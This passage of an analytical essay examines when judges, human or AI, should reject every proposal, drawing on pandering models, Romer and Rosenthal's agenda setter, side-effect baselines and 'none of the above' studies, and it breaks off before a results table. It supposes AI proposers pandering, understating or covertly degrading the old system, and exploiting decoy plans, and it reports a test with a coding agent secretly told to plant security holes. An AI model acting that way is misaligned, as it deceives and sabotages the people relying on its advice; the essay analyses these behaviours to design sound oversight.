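Now suppose an upgrade raises the value of the old system to 5.2. If the judge still expected honest advice, they would accept plan A but reject plan B. The AI system gets nothing from a rejection, so it would do better to recommend plan A even when that plan is worth only 1. But if it always recommended plan A, the judge would learn nothing from the recommendation.

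In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the AI system sometimes recommends the worse plan, and the judge sometimes rejects the better one. When plan A is worth 1 and plan B is worth 4, the AI system recommends plan A a third of the time. Otherwise, it recommends the better plan. The judge always accepts plan A but accepts plan B only a quarter of the time.

Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. When the plans are worth 1 and 4, the AI system gets 1 by recommending plan A and ¼ × 4 = 1 by recommending plan B, so it does equally well with either. Because the AI system recommends plan B less often when that plan is worth 4, a recommended plan B is now worth 5.2 on average. The old system is also worth 5.2, so the judge is willing to accept plan B some of the time.

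If *u* is the value of the old system, the chance that the AI system recommends plan A when the plans are worth 1 and 4 is

$$\frac{2u-10}{u-4}.$$

This chance rises from 0 when *u* is 5 to two-thirds when *u* is 5.5, and the judge's average payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. A poor status quo therefore keeps this adviser honest. When *u* is above 5.5, the judge can no longer trust a recommendation of either plan and keeps the old system. The judge then gets *u*, so the upgrade leaves the judge better off only if the old system is worth more than 6.

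Che and colleagues call this behaviour pandering. In the example, the AI system panders toward plan A even though plan B is worth more on average (5 compared with 4). The direction of pandering depends on how good a plan is likely to be when an honest adviser recommends it. Plan A is riskier, but an honest recommendation of it would mean that it is worth 7.

An earlier set of slides, *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2011), gives another example, in which a university department recommends one of two job candidates to a dean. The candidate from Stanford is worth between 2 and 3, and the one from Ohio State between 1 and 3. The Stanford candidate is better on average. But if the department honestly recommends the better candidate, a recommended Ohio State candidate is worth about 2.67 on average, and a recommended Stanford candidate about 2.56. A department worried that the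 dean will hire nobody therefore panders toward the Ohio State candidate.

Pandering can make it harmful to discover a small flaw that both plans share. Suppose the old system is worth 5 and an audit finds an unrepairable flaw that takes 0.3 off the value of each plan. The flaw doesn't change which plan is better, but the old system now compares with the plans as one worth 5.3 did before the audit. The AI system begins to pander, and the judge's average payoff is about 5.35. Without the audit, the advice would have been honest and the average payoff 5.7. By contrast, discovering a flaw that takes 2 off each plan raises the judge's payoff from 4 to 5, because the judge keeps the old system.

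### Giving up some of the right to reject

One remedy is for the judge to delegate the decision by promising to accept whatever the AI system recommends. The AI system then has no reason to pander, and the judge gets an average of 6 however good the old system is. In the example, delegating is better than keeping the right to reject when the old system is worth between 5 and 6. Che and colleagues prove more generally that delegation is better whenever, without it, the AI system would pander and the judge would still sometimes follow its advice.

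The judge can do better still by committing in advance to the odds of accepting each plan. In the example, the best odds are the same as before: always accept plan A, and accept plan B a quarter of the time. The difference is that the judge has promised to follow them, so the AI system no longer has to make plan B look better by recommending it less often. It can always recommend the better plan. Plan A is better half the time, so the judge's average payoff is

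$$\tfrac12\times7+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14\times5+\tfrac34u\right)=4.125+0.375u.$$

Che and colleagues give the value of this rule as 6.6, but the rule is worth that much only when the old system is also worth 6.6. If the old system is worth more, the judge should keep it.

By comparison, if an adviser always recommended the better plan, even when the judge would reject it, the judge would accept plan A, reject plan B when the old system is worth more than 5, and get 3.5 + 0.5*u* on average.

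| Value of old system | Judge keeps full right to reject | Delegation | Committed odds | Adviser that is always honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5.2 | 5.75 | 6 | 6.08 | 6.1 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.19 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.38 | 6.5 |
| 6.6 | 6.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

An honest adviser is best for the judge, but rewarding the AI system for adopted plans wouldn't make it honest. When the old system is worth 5.2, the AI system's expected reward is 4.125 if it panders and 3.5 if it is always honest. The hospital would need an adviser that stayed honest even when honesty reduced its reward.

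The judge also has to stick to the committed odds. With the old system worth 5.2, this means holding a lottery and sometimes adopting a plan that is worth only 5 on average. With a reserve price, the seller has to do the opposite and refuse bids that are better than no sale. In both cases the judge will be tempted to break the promise once the offers are in, and an AI system that expects this will behave as if there were no promise.

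A hospital that can't commit to odds could hand the decision to someone who values the old system less than the judge does. Che and colleagues find that, in their general model, where projects can take any value within a range, a well-chosen intermediary does as well as the best rule the decision-maker could commit to. Some pandering remains, but less than if the judge decided.

Their results also imply that, if the AI system can see any improvements the hospital makes to the old system before asking for advice, the hospital should either spend nothing or improve the old system so much that it no longer needs the advice. A partial upgrade costs money and encourages pandering. A decision-maker might even pay to make the alternative worse ("burning ships" in the slides).

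Che and colleagues find that a judge can also be better off not seeing information that only shows how the plans compare with each other, because pandering arises when the plans look different to the judge. A published ranking of record systems might be an example, if it doesn't show whether any of them is better than what the hospital already has. Information about how the plans compare with the old system can have benefits that offset the harm, as with the audit that finds a serious flaw.

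### One adviser or several rivals

The pandering model has one adviser with several projects, so it applies better to a single AI system offering the hospital a menu of plans than to two rival proposers. The adviser wants the judge to pick the best plan on the menu, whereas a proposer rewarded only for winning gains when the judge picks its own plan, even if the rival's is better.

Each rival AI system could still do something like pandering. If it writes many drafts and submits one, it might choose the draft most likely to be accepted instead of the best. Che and colleagues suggest that competition could make this worse, because each rival's offer is an outside option that the others have to beat. The judge might then do better with fewer proposers. Their paper leaves this for future research.

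*Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) models rival advisers who each have a single project. Each adviser privately learns whether their project is good or poor and tells the judge "High" or "Low". The judge can accept one project or decline them all, in which case every adviser draws a new project and the process repeats. The adviser whose project is accepted gets the same payoff as the judge, and the others get nothing.

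An adviser with a poor project may admit it in the hope of having a good one next time. This works only if the judge can decline everything and all the rivals have poor projects too, since otherwise the judge accepts one of theirs. Let a poor project be worth *l* and a good one *h*, and let *m* be the chance that a project is poor. With *n* advisers, everyone can be honest in equilibrium if

$$l \le \frac{m^{n-1}}{1+m+\dots+m^{n-1}}\,h.$$

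If a good project is worth $10 and 90% of projects are poor, two rivals will be honest as long as a poor project is worth no more than about $4.74. With three rivals, the limit falls to $2.99, because someone else is more likely to have a good project and win before the next round.

Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues tested this with 277 people, who played as advisers or judges for real money. Advisers with poor projects were less honest when those projects were worth $5 instead of $2, as the model predicts. Adding a third adviser also reduced honesty (*p* = 0.03) when the researchers treated every decision as independent, but the evidence was weaker when they allowed for the same person making several decisions. In a second experiment, where people repeated the task ten times with different partners, honesty declined over time.

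These results support making an AI proposer's reward depend on how well its plan works. If a poor plan earns the same reward for winning as a good one, the condition for honesty can never hold with two or more rivals. Rewarding the winner according to how many records survive the move would give a proposer with a weak plan some reason to wait. But the model assumes that a rejection leads to new, independent projects. If every new plan relied on the same bad backup, the proposer would have nothing better to wait for.

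## What does the option cost when the status quo is itself flawed?

The option to keep a bad record system can hurt the hospital in two opposite ways. The judge may overrate the old system and reject a better plan. Or the old system may be so poor that almost any plan beats it, so the option to reject screens out very few plans.

### Turning down a better plan

A judge makes a false rejection by turning down every plan when at least one was better than what happens after the rejection. Suppose the hospital receives a single plan, equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and keeping the old system is worth 3. A judge who overrates the old system by 2 accepts only plans worth more than 5, and so wrongly rejects those worth between 3 and 5. This happens 20% of the time, and the hospital loses an average of 1 each time, so the average loss over all decisions is 0.2.

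If the judge overrates the old system by *e*, the average loss in this example is

$$\frac{e}{10}\times\frac{e}{2}=\frac{e^2}{20}.$$

Small errors therefore do little harm, because the plans they shut out are barely better than the old system. Large errors do much more. With an error of 4, the judge is wrong 40% of the time and loses an average of 2 each time, which makes the average loss across all decisions 0.8.

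Underrating the old system by 2 does just as much harm, because the judge then accepts plans worth between 1 and 3. But the hospital uses the bad plan, so it discovers the mistake. After a false rejection, nobody learns how well the rejected plan would have worked, and the judge can go on overrating the old system for years.

With five independent plans, the best one falls between 3 and 5 only about 3% of the time. If the plans are all good or all bad together, having five instead of one doesn't make that outcome less likely.

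### When almost anything beats the old system

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a classic model of the opposite problem in public budgeting. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget to voters and wants the largest one they will pass. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect.

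The hospital can be modelled as a single voter that would ideally spend £50 a patient each year on its records and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a rejection leaves spending at £40, the hospital accepts anything up to £60, which is as far from its ideal as £40 is. If a rejection leaves spending at £10, it accepts anything up to £90. With an ideal of *m* and a lower fallback of *q*, the most a setter can get is 2*m* − *q*.

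The hospital is exactly as badly off at £90 as it would have been at £10. Its fallback is terrible, and its right to reject protects it only from proposals that are worse than that fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one. But in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, if it is worth building at all, doesn't depend on how good the old one was.

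They also find that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without asking them, because a guaranteed minimum budget removes the threat of having no service at all. In Oregon at the time, a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 tax base plus 6% a year, but in many districts that amount was zero. The model predicts that those districts would spend more than similar ones with a generous base, though the 1978 paper doesn't test this.

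A sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), extends the analysis to uncertain turnout and to a setter that can exploit a series of votes, much as a proposer might exploit resubmission.

Competition would normally weaken the setter. If one AI system proposes a plan at £90 a patient, another can win by proposing one at £80, and the bids should fall towards £50. Romer and Rosenthal leave open how far imperfect competition of this kind would go. But if both proposers were trained to prefer large, expensive systems, or both leave out the same work on the backup, they don't compete on that point, and the hospital faces something close to a single setter.

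The same arithmetic applies when both plans share a flaw, such as a bad backup that lowers each plan's value by 12. If the old system is worth 0, the judge rejects both plans. If the old system has deteriorated to −5, the judge accepts plan A, which is still worth −2, and would do so for any flaw that lowered its value by up to 15.

The exposure game also changes once even the flawed plan beats the old system. Exposing the flaw no longer leads to a rejection, so a proposer gains no more from exposing it than under a forced choice. Whether a rejection counts as a draw then makes no difference, and a bounty that depends on a rejection never gets paid.

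The hospital should therefore pay for a proven flaw even when it goes ahead with a plan. The bounty can be small, because a proposer that reports the flaw no longer risks its own chance of winning. The report can still be very valuable. If the hospital can test and repair the backup at a cost of 1, plan A is worth 9 instead of −2, even though the judge would have chosen plan A either way.

### Is it worth waiting for a better plan?

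A rejection often leads to another round, so the judge has to compare a flawed plan now with the chance of a better one later. Suppose the best plan on offer is worth 4. If the hospital waits three months, there is a 60% chance of a plan worth 8. Otherwise it takes the old offer, which is still worth 4. Before subtracting the cost of waiting, a rejection is worth

$$0.6\times8+0.4\times4=6.4.$$

The judge should reject the flawed plan if the failing record system costs the hospital less than 0.8 a month, and accept it if the system costs more. A rejection is worth 4.9 when the system costs 0.5 a month and 3.4 when it costs 1.

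A judge who overrates the old system can choose wrongly even when they judge the plans correctly. If the system really costs 1 a month but the judge estimates 0.5, they wait, and the hospital loses 0.6 on average.

The chance of getting a better plan matters as much as the loss from waiting. If waiting loses 0.5 a month, that chance must be above 37.5% for waiting to be worthwhile. It may be much lower if the plans share a flaw because every available AI system misreads the same log line, and the next round uses the same systems. A judge who has waited once and received nothing better might also reasonably cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, and should then stop waiting.

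Rapid improvement in AI favors waiting, as it did when davidad expected to leave ARIA's money unspent. But the calculation assumes that accepting a plan now rules out a better one later. Suppose the hospital could install the flawed plan today and replace it in three months at a loss of 2. Accepting would then be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, more than the 4.9 from waiting, and the hospital could stop using the old system immediately.

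### Three meanings of "status quo"

"Keep things as they are" could mean today's system kept exactly as it now works, a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, or that forecast revised each time the situation changes.

Suppose that, on a new scale, a proposed plan is worth 1 and the old system would be worth 3 if it kept working as it does today. But the system's maker will stop supporting it in six months, so the expected value of doing nothing is −2. If the hospital pays for an extra year of support, the expected value rises to 2.

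| Meaning of "status quo" | Value of old system | Decision on a plan worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's system, frozen | 3 | Reject |
| Forecast if nobody acts | −2 | Accept |
| Forecast after the hospital extends support | 2 | Reject |

Researchers faced the same choice when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. One approach lowers the agent's reward according to how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a poor baseline produces strange behaviour, using tests in small grid worlds that were each designed to elicit a particular mistake.

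In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of the two main penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world permanently by eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent no longer has this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

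That second baseline creates a different problem. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty keeps counting an intact vase as a side effect. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that moves with the agent. The method compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the rescue counts once and the agent has no reason to undo it. This version can miss delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Both teams therefore project the results of acting and of doing nothing forward before comparing them.

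Under a moving baseline, a plan also goes unpenalized for any harm that doing nothing would cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee inside spills, so an AI driver measured against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Similarly, if a hospital's old system is about to collapse, a plan to replace it could do a lot of the same harm as the collapse without being penalized.

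Turner and colleagues point out that choosing any of these baselines means assuming something about what already works. Using the starting state means assuming that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. Using the fixed forecast means assuming that the processes already under way lead to good outcomes, and using the moving forecast means assuming that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. For the hospital, this would mean trusting the old system, its maintenance schedule, and the staff who work around its faults, respectively.

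A judge can use different definitions of the status quo for different purposes. Suppose, on the same scale, that the plan goes badly and, with half the records moved, stopping would leave the hospital at −6 and finishing would leave it at −4. The judge should use the current forecast to decide, and so choose to finish. But the original forecast of −2 is a better basis for paying the proposer, because measured against it, the project leaves the hospital 2 worse off. Under the current forecast, the proposer would be rewarded for a gain of 2 that only reduces the harm its own project caused.

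### Later work on baselines

The choice of baseline is still unsettled. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the field and traces its important remaining problems to basic design decisions like this one.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the approach of Turner and colleagues to language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent could take, and an action is penalized more the further its scores are from those of a cautious baseline. The system raises the weight on this penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one, which holds the long-run rate of harm to a chosen target.

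A harmless fallback can be less useful than the riskier options, as one test of the method shows. A coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough patch. The fallback was a quick, minimal patch that never had a security hole. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12% of the problems, compared with 29% for always choosing the thorough one. With a target of at most 5% harmful patches, the method solved 14.3%.

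Their guarantee assumes that the baseline does no harm. Their update rule implies that a harmful baseline could trap the system. If keeping to the baseline caused harm 10% of the time and the target were 5%, the system would respond by becoming more cautious. It would then keep closer to the baseline and cause more harm, and the weight would keep rising. A committee would behave the same way if it became warier of change each time the old record system crashed.

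In a second test, on text-based games, the agent couldn't choose to do nothing. Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number. This avoids blaming the agent for harm it couldn't prevent. But if every available action does the same harm, that harm drops out of the comparison, just as an untested backup does when a judge has to pick one of two plans that share it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a suitable baseline can be hard to find, although four different baselines worked about equally well in their coding test.

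### Making the old system look worse

A plan is more likely to be approved when the judge puts a low value on the status quo, so the proposers have a reason to understate that value. Suppose the hospital knows about the bad backup, plan A is worth −2, and the old system is really worth 0. If the proposers can convince the judge that the old system is worth −5, plan A goes ahead.

Neither proposer gains by correcting the other's exaggeration if a rejection earns them nothing. Plan B's proposer has a 30% chance of winning if the judge believes the false figure and no chance if the judge learns the truth. If a rejection counts as a draw worth 0.5, plan B's proposer does better by defending the old system, because its chance of winning is only 0.3.

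The company that maintains the old system has the opposite bias, since it keeps its contract if the judge rejects both plans. It may hide crashes, but it will probably challenge an inflated count of them. The judge can therefore hear from parties with opposed interests on this question.

Proposers may also be able to actually make the old system worse. In the agenda-setter model, every £1 taken off the fallback lets the setter get £1 more. An AI system that looks after the old records while bidding to replace them could put off repairs, advise against renewing the support contract, or move the best technicians to the new project. None of these would look like sabotage, and each would be easy to justify if the old system were going to close anyway.

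Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and the setter can't change it. Even so, they expect an agency that controls its own budget proposals to prefer a low fallback. They apply this to "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress, under which programmes would have had to justify their whole budget every few years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warn that it could strengthen agencies whose work nobody wants to lose, because Congress would be choosing between the agency's figure and nothing.

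The hospital can meet the assumption of a fixed fallback by giving the proposers no control over the old system. Before the contest opens, it can also have someone who isn't proposing a plan forecast the old system's performance from crash logs instead of the proposers' descriptions. If the judge then rejects both plans, the hospital can compare the forecast with how the old system actually performs.

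### A separate bar and a better fallback

If a poor status quo sets too low a bar, judges can use a fixed standard instead. The hospital could require a successful test restore however bad the old system gets. If the old system is worth −5 and plan A is worth −2, the hospital would be threatening to reject a plan that is better than the old system, in the hope of getting one worth 9.

The threat is a gamble. If the proposers can't or won't repair the backup and the judge keeps their word, the hospital gets −5. Let *c* be the chance that the threat works. It pays if

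$$9c-5(1-c)>-2,$$

which requires *c* to be above about 21%. That is an easy condition to meet for a test that takes a day, and a hard one if the only copy of the records needs software from a company that has closed. A separate bar therefore suits particular, repairable defects better than it suits a general demand for quality.

As with a reserve price, the threat also fails if the proposers expect the judge to give in.

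Improving the fallback makes the threat easier to carry out. The hospital could buy another year of support, keep a spare server ready, or print emergency copies of the most important records. In the agenda-setter model, raising the fallback from £10 to £40 a patient lowers the most a setter can ask for from £90 to £60, which is £30 closer to the hospital's ideal. The hospital benefits even though it never uses the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal likewise conclude that, where agencies control the proposals, guaranteeing a budget above zero limits spending on important services better than threatening to cut the budget to nothing.

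This advice is for judges facing a setter. An adviser who chooses which of several plans to recommend may respond to a partial upgrade by pandering. The fallback also has to avoid the shared flaw. For example, a spare server that restores its data from the same untested backup would leave the hospital without a fallback if that backup failed.

### Small steps and deadlines

The hospital might be able to try a plan in a few wards instead of rejecting it or adopting it everywhere at once. Suppose the backup has a 50% chance of working, and plan A is worth 10 if it works and −2 if it doesn't, while keeping the old system is worth 0. Adopting the plan everywhere is worth 4 on average. Trying it first in a tenth of the wards would lose only 0.2 if the backup didn't work, and the hospital could then stop. If the trial always showed whether the backup works, it would raise the average to 4.9, before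 subtracting the loss from the delay.

A trial has to test what might fail, though, so it should include a deliberate restore from the backup. Otherwise, if the copying goes smoothly in every trial ward, nobody will need the backup and the hospital will learn nothing about it.

The steps should also be reversible. Turner and colleagues measure this by how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In one of their grid worlds, an agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, but it could never get the crate out again. Using five randomly generated goals was enough to make the agent more careful, even though none of them was to protect the crate. For the hospital, a reversible step leaves the old system running and its records up to date, so staff can return to it.

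Their measure counts improvements as well as losses, partly so that an agent has no reason to resist being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that this makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable change. A judge who preferred whichever plan changed least would have the same problem, because distance from a bad status quo is a poor measure of harm.

Taking small steps can also lower the standard a project has to meet. After each step, the hospital compares the next one with its new position, which may be worse than where it started. A project that nobody would have approved as a whole can then be approved one stage at a time. The judge can guard against this by comparing the whole project with the original forecast at each stage, and by keeping the old system in working order until the last stage.

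A deadline addresses false rejection instead. The judge could have the right to reject every plan for three months, after which the hospital has to act. This limits the loss from waiting, but the proposers also know about the deadline. If the hospital will take the flawed plan worth 4 once the deadline passes, its proposer has less reason to improve it. If the chance of a plan worth 8 then falls from 60% to 30%, and each month of waiting loses 0.5, rejecting would be worth 3.7, and the judge would do better to accept the plan worth 4 at once.

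The deadline would be safer if it triggered an outcome the proposers don't want, such as a switch to the health authority's standard product. The hospital could also require the judge to renew the rejection in writing and include a figure for what the old system has cost since the last decision.

### The reversal test

None of these remedies helps much if the judge prefers what is familiar, as experiments suggest many people do. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect this preference. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, and that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is best, because a quantity that can take many values is unlikely to be at its best level by chance.

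Their example is human intelligence, but the test also works for more ordinary things. Suppose 400 of the hospital's staff can open patient records and both plans would raise this to 600. The judge objects that wider access would threaten privacy. Would cutting access to 200 be an improvement? If not, the judge has to explain why 400 is right. A good reason might be that a review matched access to people's duties. The objection looks weaker if the number comes from a limit in an old software licence.

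Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge. The burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, so the United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. Or the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. But they add that the burden of a change comes once while its benefits continue, and that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the bad surprises outweigh the good ones in expectation.

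Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for such arguments. It uses two meanings of "status quo": the present level of something, and whatever results if nobody intervenes. Suppose a fault is about to cut the number of staff with access from 400 to 200, and the hospital installs an extra module to keep it at 400. Years later an engineer repairs the fault, and the number will rise to 600 unless someone removes the module. If the judge would leave the module alone, they apparently think 600 is better than 400. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is then a strong case for raising the number from 400 to 600 even if the fault had never occurred.

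That conclusion is slightly too strong for the hospital. It bought the module to avoid a loss, and has already paid for it by the time the engineer repairs the fault. Leaving the module in place shows that the judge likes the outcome it leads to, but not that this outcome alone would have justified buying it.

Both versions of the test require a quantity that can increase or decrease, and Bostrom and Ord say the basic test is less conclusive for large changes. Replacing a whole record system is a large change with no obvious opposite. The judge could still ask a similar but simpler question: if the hospital already had plan A, would anyone propose going back to the old system?

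### Should a flawed status quo stay the default?

People who want to keep the old system as the default can point out that they know how it fails. The nurses know which screens freeze and when to write things down on paper, and after years of use the hospital can quantify the harm. It has only estimates for the new plans, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one the judge has overrated. Suppose two plans are worth the same and the judge's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The higher estimate will be too high by about 1.1 on average. A judge could correct for this error by requiring the new plan to beat the old system by that much, and doing so wouldn't be a bias toward the old system.

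A flaw shared by all the plans justifies a further margin. If experience with similar projects suggested a 25% chance of a hidden defect that would lower a plan's value by 12, the judge should subtract 3 from the value of every plan, even without knowing what the defect is.

The other part of the argument is reversibility. A hospital that waits can usually adopt the plan next year, but one that moves every record and shuts down the old system may be unable to return to it. When the judge can't tell which choice is better, it makes sense to prefer the one that keeps both available.

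These are good reasons for a margin, but they don't determine how large it should be, and they are weakest when the existing system is already failing. The hospital knows how the old system has failed so far, but a system near the end of its life may fail in ways that aren't in the logs. The nurses' workarounds can also hide how much extra work the old system creates, since nobody counts the hours they spend copying notes from paper.

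Waiting isn't always reversible either. The support company may close, the last technician who understands the software may retire, and records the old system corrupts in the meantime may be lost for good if the backup can't be restored.

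## Do human and AI judges reject everything when they should?

Letting judges reject every plan helps only if they do so when all the plans are worse than the alternative. A judge can err by accepting a plan in that case, or by rejecting them all when one was good enough. Studies that count only one of these errors can mislead, because a judge who rejected everything would never accept a bad plan.

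Suppose half of all contests contain no acceptable plan. If a judge rejects every plan in 80% of those contests and in 20% of the others, 80% of the rejections are correct. If the judge does so in 80% of both kinds, only half of the rejections are correct, and a rejection gives no information about whether the contest contained an acceptable plan.

### Sticking with the present arrangement

One reason for wrong rejections is status quo bias, which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students a set of hypothetical decisions. In one, some students had inherited money and could put it into any of four investments. Others had inherited a portfolio that was already mostly in one of the four, and they read that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. Students tended to choose an option more often when it was the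 existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw a similar pattern in real decisions at Harvard, where long-serving staff tended to stay in older health plans that newcomers chose less often.

Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in three scenarios but not in the fourth, which was about the colour of a car.

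For the hospital, this is a drawback of listing the old system as a named candidate, because the judge may favour it simply for already being in place. Unlike the students, though, the hospital would face real costs if it switched, so a preference for the old system isn't proof of bias. The reversal test is one way to check for bias.

### Rejecting because the choice is hard

People also put off a decision when the options are difficult to compare. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. They could buy one or wait until they had learned more about the models:

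| What the shop offered | Would buy | Would wait |
|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony for $99 | 66% | 34% |
| The Sony for $99, or a top-range Aiwa for $169 | 54% | 46% |
| The Sony for $99, or an inferior Aiwa for $105 | 76% | 24% |

Adding a second good offer made people less likely to buy anything, even though the Sony was still as good a bargain, while adding a bad offer made them more likely to buy. Ravi Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) likewise found, in a series of consumer experiments, that people more often chose nothing when the options were about equally attractive, and less often when one was clearly better. These were small purchases, so the direction of the effect matters more here than its size.

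The hospital's two plans involve this kind of trade-off, since plan A is faster and plan B is cheaper. If the backup works, plan A is worth 10, plan B is worth 8, and the old system is worth 0. Picking plan B would then lose the hospital 2, while rejecting both plans would lose it 10. People seem most inclined to reject both plans when the plans are close in value, which is when picking the wrong one matters least.

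A judge who rejects plans because the choice is difficult would turn down two sound plans that are hard to compare. The same judge would approve a flawed plan that easily beats a rival with the same flaw, because a shared flaw doesn't make the comparison any harder. An AI system that may submit several plans could exploit this by including a plainly worse version of its favourite, which would make the favourite look like an easy decision.

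The hospital could guard against both problems by having the judge first compare each plan with the old system, then compare the plans with each other. If either plan passes the first comparison, a near tie between the two plans is no reason to reject both.

### People also choose when nothing fits

People also often choose an option when they should reject them all. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people recruited through social media 27 ordinary multiple-choice questions and three trick questions with no correct option. Participants averaged 26.5 on the ordinary questions but spotted an average of only 2.02 of the three trick ones, and 14 people spotted none.

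Góral and colleagues conclude that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions, but their own figures contradict this. The 50 participants caught an average of 2.02 of the three trick questions, so they missed 49 in total. The 14 who caught none account for 42 of those misses, so at most seven others missed any, and at least 29 people caught all three. Most participants therefore caught either every trick question or none, which suggests that a hospital might learn a lot about a human judge from a few test cases.

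Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418. It also cites research on eyewitnesses, who tend to identify someone even when the culprit isn't there.

### Models with no "none" to pick

Góral and colleagues also tested language models on questions with two wrong options, telling them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer anyway. On simple sums, GPT-4o never passed, although it got every sum right when the correct answer was listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time, but 99% of the time after a warning that the answer might not be among the options. The same warning raised GPT-4o's rate only to 0.9%.

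GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked an answer to an arithmetic problem even when the options were random nouns such as "chair". Models were no more likely to reject every option on medical questions, where a wrong answer could do real harm.

Some models did better on a separate set of 50 questions with harmful or plainly wrong options. For example, the options in a question about cleaning with bleach were to leave the container open indoors or to mix the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o refused 88% of these questions under the ordinary instructions, but 68% when told to choose an option regardless. So telling a model to pick a winner can suppress objections it would otherwise make.

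Training might be part of the cause. The base model Qwen2-Math-7B detected the missing answer 99% of the time, while the version trained on human preferences did so only 16% of the time. Human raters often choose the better of two wrong answers, which may teach a model to do the same. Góral and colleagues checked 50 filtered examples from a popular preference dataset and found that the preferred answer was wrong in over 40% of them. But in another family, DeepSeekMath-7B, the preference-trained version detected every missing answer, compared with 12% for a version trained only to follow instructions.

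All of these models are old now, but they show that when a judge model is forced to reply with A or B, picking plan A doesn't necessarily mean it found plan A acceptable.

### What changes when "none" is on the list

Listing "none" as an option helps, but many models still avoid it. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. On average, the models answered 73.8% of the original questions correctly, but when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, they chose it only 35% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 65.7%, down from 90.8% on the original questions.

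The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects like business ethics, where the paper gives it as 48.1% in one place and 66.3% in another. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a maths problem works out the answer first and then finds no match among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options, and one of them always looks best. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes the same explanation in its title. Choosing between hospital plans is more like business ethics, since nobody can calculate the right plan in advance and check whether it is listed.

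If the judge knew what a good plan must contain, the task would be closer to the maths questions. A fixed threshold, such as requiring a recent test restore, helps in this way because the judge can check each plan for it without deciding which is better.

The wording of the option also matters. In Tam and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% when the option read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

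Rejecting every option is easier when the options are obviously wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Two of them chose "none of the above" almost every time when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, but did badly when the wrong options were plausible. Competing proposers have a strong incentive to make their plans plausible.

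Models can learn to choose "none" more often, but they may then choose it when another option is correct. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model on questions with and without a correct option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. Part of that fall may be misleading, because the untrained model avoided "none" and so effectively chose among fewer options.

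A study from September 2026 shows a similar trade-off in newer models. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, asked eleven models questions about long passages and removed the correct answers to two in every five. In one format, each question had its own short list with "none of these" printed on it. In the other, the models matched five questions to a single pool of options, and the instructions allowed them to answer "none" without listing it. The results for three of the models were:

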